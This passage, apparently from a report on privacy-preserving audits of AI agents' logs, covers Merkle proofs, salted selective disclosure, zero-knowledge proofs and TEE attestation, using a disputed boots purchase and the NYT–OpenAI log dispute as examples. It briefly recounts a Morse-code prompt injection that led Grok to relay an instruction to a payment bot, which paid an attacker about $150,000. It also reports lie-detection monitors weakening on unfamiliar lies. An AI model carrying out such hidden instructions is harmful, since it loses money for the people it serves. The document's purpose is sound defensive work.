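The other two simulations show that whether seeing less lowers accuracy depends on the claim. In one, the auditor estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups on average. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector was reasonably large, while more access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The classifier's answers already contained the relevant information, so the auditor mainly needed more of them.

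The last simulation tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access mattered more here, since using one inner layer raised the average score by 0.13, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data did not fully make up for a lack of access. A detector with 3,000 transcripts and no inner layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a detector with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. Even with the fullest access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds of lies. For one of these kinds, extra access made some detectors worse.

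Checking the vendor's 1% claim is like comparing two groups, in that the auditor needs a little information from many cases. If that similarity holds, a few fields from thousands of sessions would be better evidence than a handful of complete traces. But these experiments varied access to models' internals and did not cover agents' logs, which remain for later work, so they support the general pattern more than any particular rule for traces.

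If limiting an auditor's access lowers accuracy, the remaining access is not sufficient and so, by definition, is not least-privilege. Nobody can therefore promise in advance that a least-privilege audit will be small, because for some claims the least sufficient access may be nearly the whole trace.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A US court has already had to choose between full and narrow disclosure of AI logs, though the logs contained chatbot conversations rather than an agent's actions. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, alleging among other things that ChatGPT can reproduce their articles word for word. In May 2024, they asked for the logs related to their content.

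The two sides first had to agree on a sample, because OpenAI compresses old conversations and says it can't search them without unpacking them. The publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. In August 2025 the publishers chose nearly all of these from a metadata-only list that OpenAI had supplied, much like choosing records from an index.

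OpenAI and the publishers then disagreed about what the publishers would receive. The publishers wanted all 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and said OpenAI had agreed to this. In its objection to the court, OpenAI (2025) denied that and said it had offered to search the sample and hand over the relevant conversations. In a separate letter, OpenAI (2025) said the searches would include n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in another text. The publishers refused, partly because negotiating the search terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking. They had earlier estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. According to OpenAI, they later argued for 14% to 24%, the share of conversations in which people seek information of any kind.

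In early November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. By OpenAI's account, she thought that removing identifying details and restricting access to the evidence through a protective order were adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that its process was not designed to remove private material that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details or confidential source code. It also pointed out that the Times had resisted handing over 82,150 of its own user logs.

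OpenAI relied on two precedents that come close to a legal rule of least privilege. In 2010, a federal appeals court overturned an order to give thousands of wiretapped conversations to the financial regulator, because the lower court had not limited the order to relevant conversations. In 2021, a New York judge ordered a search of a weight-loss app's chat logs for relevant chats and held that the plaintiffs were not entitled to the rest, which came from about 2,500 users.

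Despite these precedents, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order against OpenAI's proposal on January 5, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026), he found that Wang had weighed privacy sufficiently and said that no case law requires a court to order the least burdensome disclosure. On this view, a party may propose a least-privilege audit but has no right to one. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) explains that conversations without any of the publishers' text still counted as relevant because they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use.

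The publishers also worried, reasonably, that a search would miss relevant conversations. Checking a random sample of the conversations the search rejected could have addressed this, but the sample would have to be large because relevant conversations are so rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.006% of the rejected conversations were relevant, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 of them and find nothing relevant, which is a lot of private conversations but one four-hundredth of 20 million.

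Full disclosure caused further problems. More people gained access because the court also ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to a second group of plaintiffs, an order OpenAI (2025) complained about in December. OpenAI had warned that it would remove private details more thoroughly if it had to hand over everything. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* that on January 15 Wang told the company it had redacted far too much and must redo the work. In March she ordered it to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

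In July 2026 the publishers asked the court for sanctions, challenging the assumption that OpenAI could be trusted to select the evidence. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI falsely told the court it couldn't search its training data and logs, deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and replaced millions of those the plaintiffs had chosen for the sample. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the New York Times of trying to invade users' privacy (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). OpenAI opposed the motion on August 14 (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). As of early November, the court had not ruled on the main copyright questions (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

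If the allegations are true, OpenAI's narrower offer would have let OpenAI run the search itself after it had misled the court about its ability to search. A neutral expert could have run the search instead, without showing OpenAI the publishers' search terms or giving the publishers access to unrelated conversations.

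## Revealing selected records and fields

The publishers suing OpenAI did not trust the company to choose the evidence. Cryptography can show a party that each item it receives is unaltered and comes from a log fixed before the dispute began, but it can't make the other side choose those items honestly. In the boots dispute, the vendor wants to show the arbitrator only the record of the $80 payment, and the arbitrator wants to know that this record is the original.

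A Merkle tree lets the arbitrator verify selected records without having the whole log. With a single hash of the whole log, the arbitrator would need every record to recompute the hash.

### One record among 1,024

Suppose the vendor's log for the night of the purchase holds 1,024 records, and one of them is the $80 payment. The vendor builds the tree as follows:

1. It hashes each record, which gives 1,024 hashes.
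2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512.
3. It repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, after ten rounds in all. This last hash is the root, and the vendor publishes it that night.

To reveal the payment record months later, the vendor gives the arbitrator the record and ten hashes. The first is the hash of the record next to it. The second covers the neighbouring pair of records, the third the neighbouring four, and so on up to the tenth, which covers the other half of the log. These ten "sibling" hashes stand in for the other 1,023 records. The arbitrator hashes the payment record, joins the result to the first sibling and hashes again, then repeats this with each remaining sibling. If the final result equals the published root, the payment record was in the log that night, exactly as it reads now.

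To hide a later change to the shop's name, the vendor would have to find a different record with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for the hash functions in common use.

A proof of ten 32-byte hashes takes 320 bytes, and doubling the length of the log adds one hash. Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that identify websites, uses the same method for billions of certificates. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such logs for agents, cites earlier work showing that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only about 3 kilobytes.

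The proof reveals the payment's position in the log and roughly how long the log is. Like a hash chain, it can't expose a payment the vendor never logged.

### A recorder for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* applies this method to agents' actions. The recorder stores each action in two parts. The payload contains the details, such as the arguments, the result and any human approval, and the recorder can encrypt it. A short event record contains the payload's hash, a sequence number, the time and the name of the tool. The recorder builds its trees from the event records, so the vendor can prove that its agent called the payment tool at a certain time without revealing who received the money. If the arbitrator needs to know the recipient, the vendor releases the key to that payload, and the arbitrator checks the decrypted contents against the hash.

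Every payload has its own encryption key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't use them to work out the others. But the recorder derives the keys for each batch from one batch key, and anyone who obtains that key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch. The designers therefore promise selective disclosure only when the audited party cooperates.

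The recorder also links each batch's root to the previous batch's root and posts the result to a public blockchain, so the vendor can't show different histories to different people. The designers recommend a blockchain mainly for parties who have not agreed on a neutral third party. If the parties have agreed on one, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

In tests on simulated workloads, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing each batch of 100 events took about 30 milliseconds. Posting the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. The system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history that the researchers introduced at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone missed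 changes to the last event because no later entry depended on it.

The only real agent data in the tests were 38 events from five coding runs, so the system's overhead is better established than its value in a dispute. The recorder also can't detect actions that never reach it, as its designers acknowledge.

If the vendor loses a record's payload or its key, the root still proves that the record existed, but nobody can read it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, deletes personal data by erasing the encrypted contents of records after a set period. It keeps their hashes, so the log can still be verified and still shows what the system decided. If the vendor had erased the contents of the boots payment record in this way, the arbitrator could learn that the system had allowed a payment but not which shop received it. A vendor that expects to lose a dispute has a reason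 to erase early, so a contract should set the retention period and suspend deletion once a customer complains.

### Keeping fields out of the log

Even a single record can contain more than is needed to settle a claim. A payment record may include a memo to someone's brother about his gift, and the subject line of an email may name a patient.

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) deals with this before the data reaches the log. In Oswal's system, an agent must get permission from a checking service before it acts, and the service writes each decision to a permanent log. The service needs some information about the action to apply the rules, but rarely every detail. For instance, a rule against emailing people outside the company depends only on the part of the address after the @.

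Oswal therefore classifies each field of an action, because classifying whole actions forces a bad choice. If the system treated all emails as sensitive, no rule could refer to the recipient. If it treated none as sensitive, every subject line would end up in the log. Each field instead belongs to one of three tiers:

- A "policy" field is useful to a rule and does not identify anyone, such as the size of an email. The service receives it as it is.
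- A "derived" field is useful but identifying, such as the recipient's address. The service receives only a projection, a less revealing value that software on the agent's side computes from it.
- A "payload" field has no legitimate use in any rule, such as the subject line. The service never receives it.

A field that nobody has classified counts as payload, so forgetting one may break a rule but will not leak data.

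In Oswal's worked example, an agent sends Jane Doe an email with the subject "patient 778812 discharge summary" and two attachments. The checking service receives the domain of her email address, the message size and the number of attachments. Her name and the subject line stay on the agent's side.

Oswal describes five main projections, and none of them hides everything:

| Projection | What it keeps | What it can still give away |
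|---|---|---|
| Recipient domain | The part of an email address after the @ | The recipient's organisation, and over time everyone the company writes to |
| Known payee | Whether the payee is on an approved list | Only that yes or no |
| Service host | The name of the outside service the agent called | The subject of the request, if the service is a specialist one |
| Route template | The form of the request, with identifiers replaced by a placeholder | Its purpose, and any name that doesn't look like an identifier |
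| Directory | The folder that holds a file, without the file's name | The kind of file, such as a patient record |

The known-payee projection gives the arbitrator an almost exact answer about the boots without revealing the shop or the rest of the list. Revealing the service host gives much less privacy. If the shopping agent calls a pharmacy's site, the site's name alone reveals a good deal about the tablets. Oswal has no remedy for this, since a rule about which services an agent may use can't work without their names.

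Oswal applied the tiers to 19 fields across five types of action. Eleven fields go to the service unchanged, six become projections, and two stay on the agent's side. Eight of the 19 fields (42%), including the most identifying ones, therefore never reach the service in their original form. These figures describe Oswal's own reference policies. The system runs only in a few private pilots, and other companies' rules might require sending more fields unchanged.

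### A record number that got through

The directory projection originally kept the file's name. It replaced any piece of the path that looked like an identifier, meaning one made up entirely of digits or a long code in a standard format. This failed on one of the project's own sample files, "patient-record-778812". Because the number was attached to ordinary words, the projection left the whole name in its output.

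An automated test caught the mistake because it searched the entire output for the sensitive value. A test that checked only for misplaced values would have missed it, because the sensitive value appeared where the projection's result belonged.

Oswal fixed this by dropping the last part of the path. Doing so removes identifiers even in forms the programmer wouldn't have thought to clean out of a name. But rules can then no longer refer to file names or types, so a company can't let an agent read only the spreadsheets in a folder. In a dispute, the vendor should likewise leave out the whole memo rather than try to remove the brother's name. In the study by Xu, Wang and colleagues, pattern-based redaction failed in much the same way when it missed an encoded email address.

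### Hash first, minimise afterwards

The log must still be tied to what the agent did. Before removing anything, the software on the agent's side hashes the full parameters, including the subject line, and the log stores this hash next to the decision. If someone later produces the original email, an auditor can hash it and check that the result matches the stored hash.

The order matters because if the system hashed the reduced version, the log would commit only to what was left, and nobody could check the subject line against it. What each hash covered would also depend on the tiers in force that day. Hashing the full parameters first lets a company reclassify a field at any time without affecting old entries. Oswal added the tiers to a system that already had a log, and every earlier entry still verified.

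The checking service never sees the full parameters, so it has to accept whatever hash the agent's side reports. A dishonest vendor may want to report a false hash in a dispute, though Oswal argues that this risk is limited, partly because the company would be forging evidence about itself. The vendor's software also computes the projections, so an entry marked "known payee" is an unverified claim by the vendor. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a projection matches the hashed parameters, but Oswal has not built one. In the boots dispute, the card company's record is a simpler way to check who received the money.

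Whoever sets the tiers also decides what the log reveals. Reclassifying the subject line as a policy field would send every subject into the permanent log, with no blocked action to alert anyone. Oswal offers an agent-side setting that can only reduce what the agent sends, but the setting is off by default.

### Why guessable values need a salt

Oswal's hash has two further limits in a dispute. It covers all the parameters together, so the arbitrator can't check the recipient without also seeing the memo. It also contains no random value, so anyone who guesses the parameters can confirm the guess.

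Suppose a stranger obtains the log entry for the boots payment and knows that the amount was $80 and the memo was blank, but not which shop was paid. An ordinary laptop could try the names of 100,000 online shops in about a second. The six-digit number in the patient email has only a million possible values, but guessing it is harder because the stranger would also need the hashes of the attachments. Guessing can also expose a neighbouring record in a Merkle tree, since the first sibling is that record's hash.

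The secret random number that prevents such guessing is called a salt. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a 2025 internet standard by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, recommends at least 128 random bits. With a salt of that length, a guesser would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ salts for every shop on the list. The arbitrator doesn't have to guess, because the vendor hands over the salt along with the shop's name. The vendor can't pick a new salt later to make another shop match the hash, because that would again require finding two inputs with the same hash.

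The standard gives every field its own salt, which also lets the holder of a document reveal one field at a time. The issuer hashes each field's salt, name and value together and signs a list of the hashes. The holder can then reveal any field by disclosing its salt, name and value. The reader hashes these and checks that the result is in the signed list, but learns nothing about the other fields. If all fields shared one salt, revealing one field would let the reader test guesses about the others. The issuer can also add decoy hashes to hide the number of fields.

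Salts don't stop readers from recognising a document they have seen before. Two arbitrators who compared what they received could tell that it was the same signed list, even if each had seen different fields. The issuer can avoid this by issuing several copies with fresh salts, but it can still recognise every copy.

An older technique, the redactable signature, lets someone remove parts of a signed document while the signature on the rest remains valid. Both methods require the signer to see the full contents first, but Oswal's tiers keep sensitive values from ever reaching the checking service that signs the log. The approaches work together, with the tiers limiting what enters the log and the signatures limiting what is later disclosed from it.

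### Opening one entry on the merchant list

Payment companies are starting to use salted fields for purchases by agents. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard Google announced in 2025, records a user's permission in a signed document called a mandate. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the permission can include a list of allowed merchants, and the agent can reveal each merchant separately. When it pays, the agent must reveal only the parts needed to check that payment. To pay for the boots, it would reveal the entry for the boot shop and leave the pharmacy's entry as a salted hash.

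This arrangement would also suit the customer's dispute. Proving that a shop is missing from a list normally means opening the whole list, but proving that it is there means opening only one entry. The contract could therefore require the vendor to open the boot shop's entry or refund the $80. If the customer is right, the vendor has no such entry to open, and the arbitrator learns nothing about her other shops. An honest vendor that lost a record would also have to pay the refund, which gives it a reason to keep good records. The customer would need to have signed the list before the purchase, because otherwise the vendor could add the shop afterwards.

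AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that the parties can combine the mandates with signed receipts as evidence in a dispute, but it doesn't specify how long they must keep these records or how an arbitrator would obtain them. The payment mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed basket, so the card network can link the payment to the purchase without seeing the items. If identical baskets always produced identical signatures, someone could collect signed baskets and use them to work out which items a hash represents. AP2 therefore requires signatures that include fresh randomness, which acts as a salt. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* also uses selective disclosure and says that parties to a dispute can verify transaction details without exposing sensitive information more widely.

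*Mandato* (2026) applies the same idea to agents' logs in general. It replaces sensitive argument values with hashes that the operator can open later, so the log doesn't have to store personal data in bulk.

### Adding up what the arbitrator learns

Xie and Li (2026) offer a way in *OCELOT* to keep a running total of what an arbitrator has learned, although they designed it to control what agents send out while working rather than what auditors see.

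OCELOT limits how much disclosures can improve an observer's best guess at a secret. If a disclosure raises the chance that the guess is right from p to q, it leaks log₂(q/p) bits. For example, a disclosure that raises an arbitrator's chance of guessing a customer's illness from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4 leaks 2 bits. OCELOT looks up a leakage value for each disclosure, adds it to a running total, and refuses or coarsens any disclosure that would take the total over a fixed limit. A limit of 4 bits lets the observer's chance rise at most sixteenfold, provided the leakage values are right.

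The tests support keeping a running total of the information an observer gains. Under four defences without a cumulative budget, the observer gained more than 4 bits in 16.4% to 52.6% of runs, though some of these defences checked every release. OCELOT's total stayed within budget in all 22,585 runs, as its design guarantees.

Estimating how much each kind of disclosure reveals is harder. Xie and Li had language models guess secrets from at least 500 examples of each kind and made a cautious estimate of how much the disclosures improved the guesses. When two stronger models made the guesses, the improvement stayed within the estimate in 92.1% of cases, short of the 95% target. Adding a safety margin raised this to 95.3%. On 200 real agent runs, the figure was 89.4% before the margin. More capable models will probably infer more, so the estimates would need regular updating.

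In an audit, refusing a field because the budget has run out could leave the claim undecidable, so the total would serve better as a warning than as a limit. OCELOT also multiplies the amount a disclosure adds to the total by two or four for less trusted recipients, so the total no longer measures what anyone has learned. The meter counts only the secrets that someone has listed in advance, so if nobody lists the customer's health, revealing a pharmacy's name may add nothing to the total.

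An arbitrator also can't assume that every answer reveals the same amount of information. If few customers buy blood-pressure tablets, learning that a customer bought them reveals much more than learning that she didn't. Until someone has calibrated a measure of this for disputes, a list of the fields and answers each person has received would be more dependable than a total in bits. The customer could read the list and object before the arbitrator opened the next field.

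## Proving a claim without showing the record

When the vendor opens a field, the arbitrator reads it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the vendor show that records satisfy a rule without opening any of them. The vendor, as the prover, produces a short file from the hidden records, and the arbitrator, as the verifier, runs a check on that file. The method has three defining properties:

- Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the proof passes.
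- Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of making a false statement pass.
- Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives a small example with all three properties. The prover knows a secret number, 7, and has published 13, the remainder after dividing 2⁷ by 23. Anyone can work out the 7 from the 13 when the numbers are this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with numbers as large as those in real systems.

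1. The prover picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 5.
3. The prover computes 3 + 5 × 7 = 38 and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 5. (The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic.)
4. The verifier checks that 2⁵ and 8 × 13⁵ leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 9.

An honest prover always passes. A cheat who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges, and real systems have so many challenges that a guess has almost no chance of succeeding. The verifier learns nothing about the secret 7, because anyone could have made up the same exchange by choosing the challenge and the final answer first and working back to the opening 8.

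In practice, the prover computes the challenge by hashing the statement and its own opening message. The verifier then doesn't have to send the prover anything, so an arbitrator can check the proof months later.

A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, extends the idea to ordinary programs. It runs the program, records every intermediate state in a table, and proves that the table satisfies equations representing the rules of the computation. One equation might require a number to be the sum of two others. The arbitrator checks the proof without rerunning the program or seeing the table. If the software omits an equation, a false result may pass, so soundness depends on the code as well as the mathematics. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) tests six zkVMs for such faults.

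### The shopping claim as a program

Suppose the vendor committed to the trace on the night of the purchase, and the customer had already signed a commitment to her merchant list. The vendor could then prove that a trace matches the first commitment, a list matches the second, and every payment in that trace went to a merchant on that list. The program hashes the trace and the list with their salts, compares the results with the two commitments, and looks up the recipient of each payment in the list.

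- The two commitments, the program and its result are public.
- The trace, the list and the salts stay hidden.
- The arbitrator checks that the vendor published the first commitment that night, that the customer signed the second, that the program is the one the parties agreed on, and that the proof passes.

If the boot shop was not on the list, the vendor can't produce a valid proof. As with salted list entries, the contract could require the vendor to provide a proof or a refund.

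If the customer kept the signed list and its salt, she could also prove, without revealing the list, that the shop in the card company's record is not on it.

The boots dispute doesn't need such a proof, since opening one payment record and one list entry reveals almost as little. The proof is more useful for the vendor's 1% claim. One program could read all 10,000 committed traces, count the sessions that broke the rule, and output only whether the count was at most 100. Separate proofs for each session would reveal which ones failed. If the vendor published a noisy count instead, a proof could also show that the vendor had drawn the noise honestly.

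The program works only if the trace and the AP2 mandate's list of allowed merchants identify merchants in the same way. Cryptocurrency payments go to an address rather than a named merchant, so *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) recommends that mandates for these payments include the merchant's addresses or let trusted software look them up. The list is also optional, and without it the program has nothing to check a payment against. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, recommends that the software that shows users a mandate tell them when the list is missing.

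### Proofs built for agents

*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) presents a system for agents that communicate through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. After a session, an agent proves to an outside auditor that every message had the required format and belonged to exactly one of eight types, that the published count of each type is correct, and that the messages match a published list of hashes. The auditor doesn't see the messages, though the other agent in the conversation does.

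Such a proof would establish how many messages of each type the shopping agent sent, but not which shop it paid. The system also limits messages to 64 bytes, which is too short for many tool calls. The hashes contain no salt, so the auditor could identify a predictable message by guessing. Jing and Qi also describe a proof of how many tokens an agent used, which would help in billing disputes. However, their published circuit (the set of equations behind the proof) doesn't count tokens.

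Gopalakrishna's system, a gateway between agents, is closer to a spending rule. In its worked example, from a brokerage, one agent has to show another that a client's order is within a $10 million cap without revealing that the order is for $7.35 million. Specifically, the first agent proves that it knows an amount v and a random number r that match a public commitment, and that v lies between 0 and the cap.

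The commitment to an amount v is C = vG + rH, where G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and r acts as a salt. Anyone can subtract one commitment from another without opening either. The gateway subtracts the order's commitment from the cap and gets a commitment to the unused part of the cap, here $2.65 million. The agent then proves that the order and the unused part, in cents, both lie between 0 and 2³², or about 4.3 billion. An order for $12.5 million would leave minus $2.5 million, and the proof for the unused part would fail because negative numbers wrap round to enormous ones in this arithmetic.

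The amount stays with the agent that makes the proof. The other agent, the gateway and the log get only the commitment, the proof and details of the request. The proof also covers the order's reference, both agents' identities, the rule's version and a fresh random number from the gateway, so nobody can reuse it for a different order. Gopalakrishna ran eleven attack tests, including replayed and altered proofs, and all came out as intended. Observers can still see which rule an agent invoked and when, and a burst of checks against a trading cap suggests a burst of trading. The boots dispute needs a proof that a shop belongs to a list. The design includes this kind of proof, but Gopalakrishna has not yet benchmarked it.

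In *CATP*, Zhou (2026) describes a tool that checks the actions of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, against a local policy and signs receipts for its decisions. An optional zero-knowledge proof shows that an action met an authorization rule, but it covers a narrower set of rules than the policy. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a more general arrangement, in which an agent supplies a certificate with its action and the recipient checks the certificate against a fixed policy.

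*INTCC* (Bing, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes the nearest match to the shopping proof, a system that lets outside human analysts work on private data inside a TEE. A monitor in the TEE records each operation, commits to the finished record, and proves that the committed record obeyed the data owner's policy, for example that only data cleared for release left the TEE. The data owner and the auditor never see the analysts' methods. A shopping proof would have the same form, with the merchant rule in place of the data policy. Bing and colleagues tested the system on data analysis and on fine-tuning language models, but not on agents' traces.

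### What the proofs cost

Some proof systems need a trusted set-up, in which someone creates public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so the vendor must not run the set-up alone. Other systems use only public randomness. *zk-X509* (2026), a paper on private identity checks, describes the choice between the two as a trade-off against proof size and checking time.

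The most careful comparison of computing time is for machine-learning models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that must prove to an auditor that its approved model computed a credit score from approved data, while keeping the model secret. For two very small models, a proof took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, roughly 100,000 times as long as the 5 to 7 millionths of a second the models took to give an answer. A proof for an image model took about 7.8 seconds at every size from 415,000 to 3.5 million parameters, because the software padded each version to the same number of rows.

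| System | What it proves | Set-up | Time to prove | Time to check | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and Qi | Counts of message types | Trusted | Shown only in graphs | Shown only in graphs | Two machines with AMD 6850H processors |
| Gopalakrishna | A 32-bit number is within range | No trusted set-up | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | One virtual processor |
| Zhou | An action met a narrow rule | Trusted, with test keys only | 50.8 ms | 0.86 ms | Intel Core i9 |
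| Bing and colleagues | A session's whole record obeyed a policy | Not stated | 8.6 to 9.3 s | Not reported | AMD EPYC server |
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | A small model computed an answer | Trusted | 0.4 to 0.7 s | 0.15 to 0.33 s | Apple M4 Pro |

The times are not directly comparable because the statements differ so much. Gopalakrishna's benchmark covers one range, but a spending cap needs two, so a full check may take up to twice as long. Zhou's figure excludes building the equations, and a complete run that includes this step takes about half a second. Jing and Qi report that their system's overhead is less than 4.14% of communication costs in sessions of eight messages. The system generates the proof afterwards, so the agents don't have to wait for it.

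Bing and colleagues acknowledge that nine seconds is too slow for interactive work with frequent audits, but the delay hardly matters in a dispute that lasts weeks. At the same rate, 10,000 shopping sessions would take one server about 25 hours. This is a rough estimate, since shopping traces may be longer and combining the results into one count would add work, but a vendor could still run the job once a month.

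Sampling would reduce proving time. When Scaramuzza and colleagues proved one answer in 1,000, the average time per answer fell to about 1.5 milliseconds, though only the sampled answers had the full guarantee. The vendor would still have to commit to everything before learning which sessions the auditor had picked. But if the auditor asks for a separate proof for each sampled session, it will learn which ones failed.

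### A valid proof about a false record

A proof about a committed trace doesn't show that the trace was true when the vendor recorded it. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap. If the vendor records the pharmacy as the recipient of the $80 when the money went elsewhere, the program finds the pharmacy on the list and the proof passes. The proof system has worked correctly, because every payment in the committed trace is recorded as going to a listed merchant. The proof also can't detect a payment that the vendor never logged.

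Software can also lose information by accident before anyone commits to the record. Zhou gave the part of CATP that handles Codex two commands, one that prints "a b" and one that prints "ab". That part joined the pieces of each command with spaces, so both commands produced the same record and the same hash. No later proof could show which command the agent had run. Zhou used made-up inputs and did not establish that Codex would produce them in practice, but a shopping log that shortened merchants' names could similarly record two shops under the same name.

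Gopalakrishna prefers to run the proving software next to the system that holds the original data, and have that system sign the commitment. In the boots dispute, the card company could sign a commitment to each payment's recipient, and the vendor's program could check the signature as part of the proof. The arbitrator then wouldn't have to trust the vendor's log, and still wouldn't learn the recipient's name. If the agent had its own card number, a signed monthly statement would also reveal any card payment the vendor had left out.

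A trusted execution environment (TEE) can prove which program read the data. In a second design by Gopalakrishna, the TEE's attestation includes a hash of the commitment, and the proof depends on a hash of the attestation, so nobody can replace one and keep the other. So far the design has run only with a mock attestation service, which provides no security. Even on real hardware, the attestation would identify the program but not show that the data it received was genuine, so the program would need its own encrypted connection to the card company.

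In INTCC, the monitor records operations that take place inside the TEE, so the gap between the record and what happened is smaller. A shopping agent's payment, however, takes place at a bank, so the TEE could record only what other computers reported about it.

Audits of models have a similar weakness. The bank in Scaramuzza and colleagues' example could commit to the approved model and prove claims about it, but use a different model for its customers. The researchers call this the deployment integrity gap and suggest closing it with evidence from the running service, such as attestation by a TEE.

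### Claims about meaning

A program can settle a claim if the rule depends only on recorded fields and exact comparisons, as with spending caps, approved recipients, expiry dates and counts. Hua and colleagues' insurance system already expresses some promises this way, though without zero-knowledge proofs. They also discuss an attack in which someone hid an instruction in Morse code and got the chatbot Grok to pass it on to a payment bot, which sent the attacker about $150,000 in cryptocurrency. A program could settle a claim about that payment by comparing the recipient and the amount with registered limits, without information about how the attacker fooled the chatbot.

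The claim "The agent disclosed nothing identifying" can't be reduced to comparisons of this kind. The vendor could prove that a search of every outgoing message found no names, phone numbers or email addresses. But that search would miss a message about "the retired ferry captain who lives above the bakery", which could identify one man to anyone in his town. Whether a description identifies someone depends on what its readers know, and the trace doesn't record that. So although the proof guarantees that the search ran correctly, the search is a poor test of the claim.

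Claims that an agent stayed within its task have the same problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents get permission to act, observes that the meaning of a delegated task doesn't reduce to a numerical range. A customer who tells the agent to "get what I need for the trip" hasn't set a limit that a program could check the boots against.

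A language model could judge such claims, and the vendor could in principle prove that a particular model had produced the verdict. Generating the proof would take a lot of computation. A single pass through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, takes more than 100 million multiplications, and *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving language models' computations, is meant for uses that can wait minutes for a proof. Gopalakrishna cites 2024 work in which a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took about 15 minutes. Even a faster proof would show only that the model gave this verdict, which could be wrong.

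*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides the data but does not try to prove the verdict. The software converts a proposed tool call into numbers and encrypts them, and an outside auditor computes a safety score without decrypting them. On 1,252 test cases, the system had an average F1 score of 0.840, where 1 would mean no missed violations and no false alarms. That may be accurate enough to flag a call for review, but it is weak grounds for refusing a customer's refund.

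The parties can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing in advance on a narrower claim, for example that no message contained the customer's name, address or phone number as written in her account. A program can check that exactly. If the dispute is about whether someone could have recognised her, a person or a model has to judge, and either may get it wrong.

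## An AI auditor that reads the records and answers only yes or no

Someone has to read and understand an agent's messages to check the claim that it disclosed nothing identifying. An arbitrator who reads them learns everything the customer wrote. *Agentic Witnessing*, which Antony Rowstron of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency published in April 2026, has a language model read the private records instead. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the arbitrator receives only yes-or-no answers to questions about the records.

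### Remote attestation, step by step

Before the vendor hands over private traces, and before the arbitrator relies on the answers, both need to know which program is running in the TEE. Remote attestation provides that evidence. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes the usual procedure:

1. When the TEE starts, the processor hashes the code and settings it has loaded. This hash is called the measurement.
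2. The arbitrator sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a secret key that only genuine chips hold.
4. The arbitrator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the measurement with the hash of the program they expected, and checks the nonce, which rules out an old report.

The arbitrator can recognise the right measurement only if someone has published the program for inspection, as Rowstron's design requires. Even then, the report shows only that the agreed program started in a genuine TEE. Bicakci stresses that the report does not show whether the model inside made a good decision.

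### Three parties and four answers

Rowstron calls the three parties the verifier, the prover and the auditor. In a dispute about the shopping agent, the arbitrator would be the verifier, who asks the questions, and the vendor would be the prover, who holds the records. The auditor is the language model in the TEE. The arbitrator's side also uses a language model, which breaks a broad question into narrow ones and chooses each in the light of earlier answers. An audit runs as follows:

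1. The vendor signs a ticket that limits the number of questions, for example to 40, and the number of times the auditor may consult the records for each question, for example to 50.
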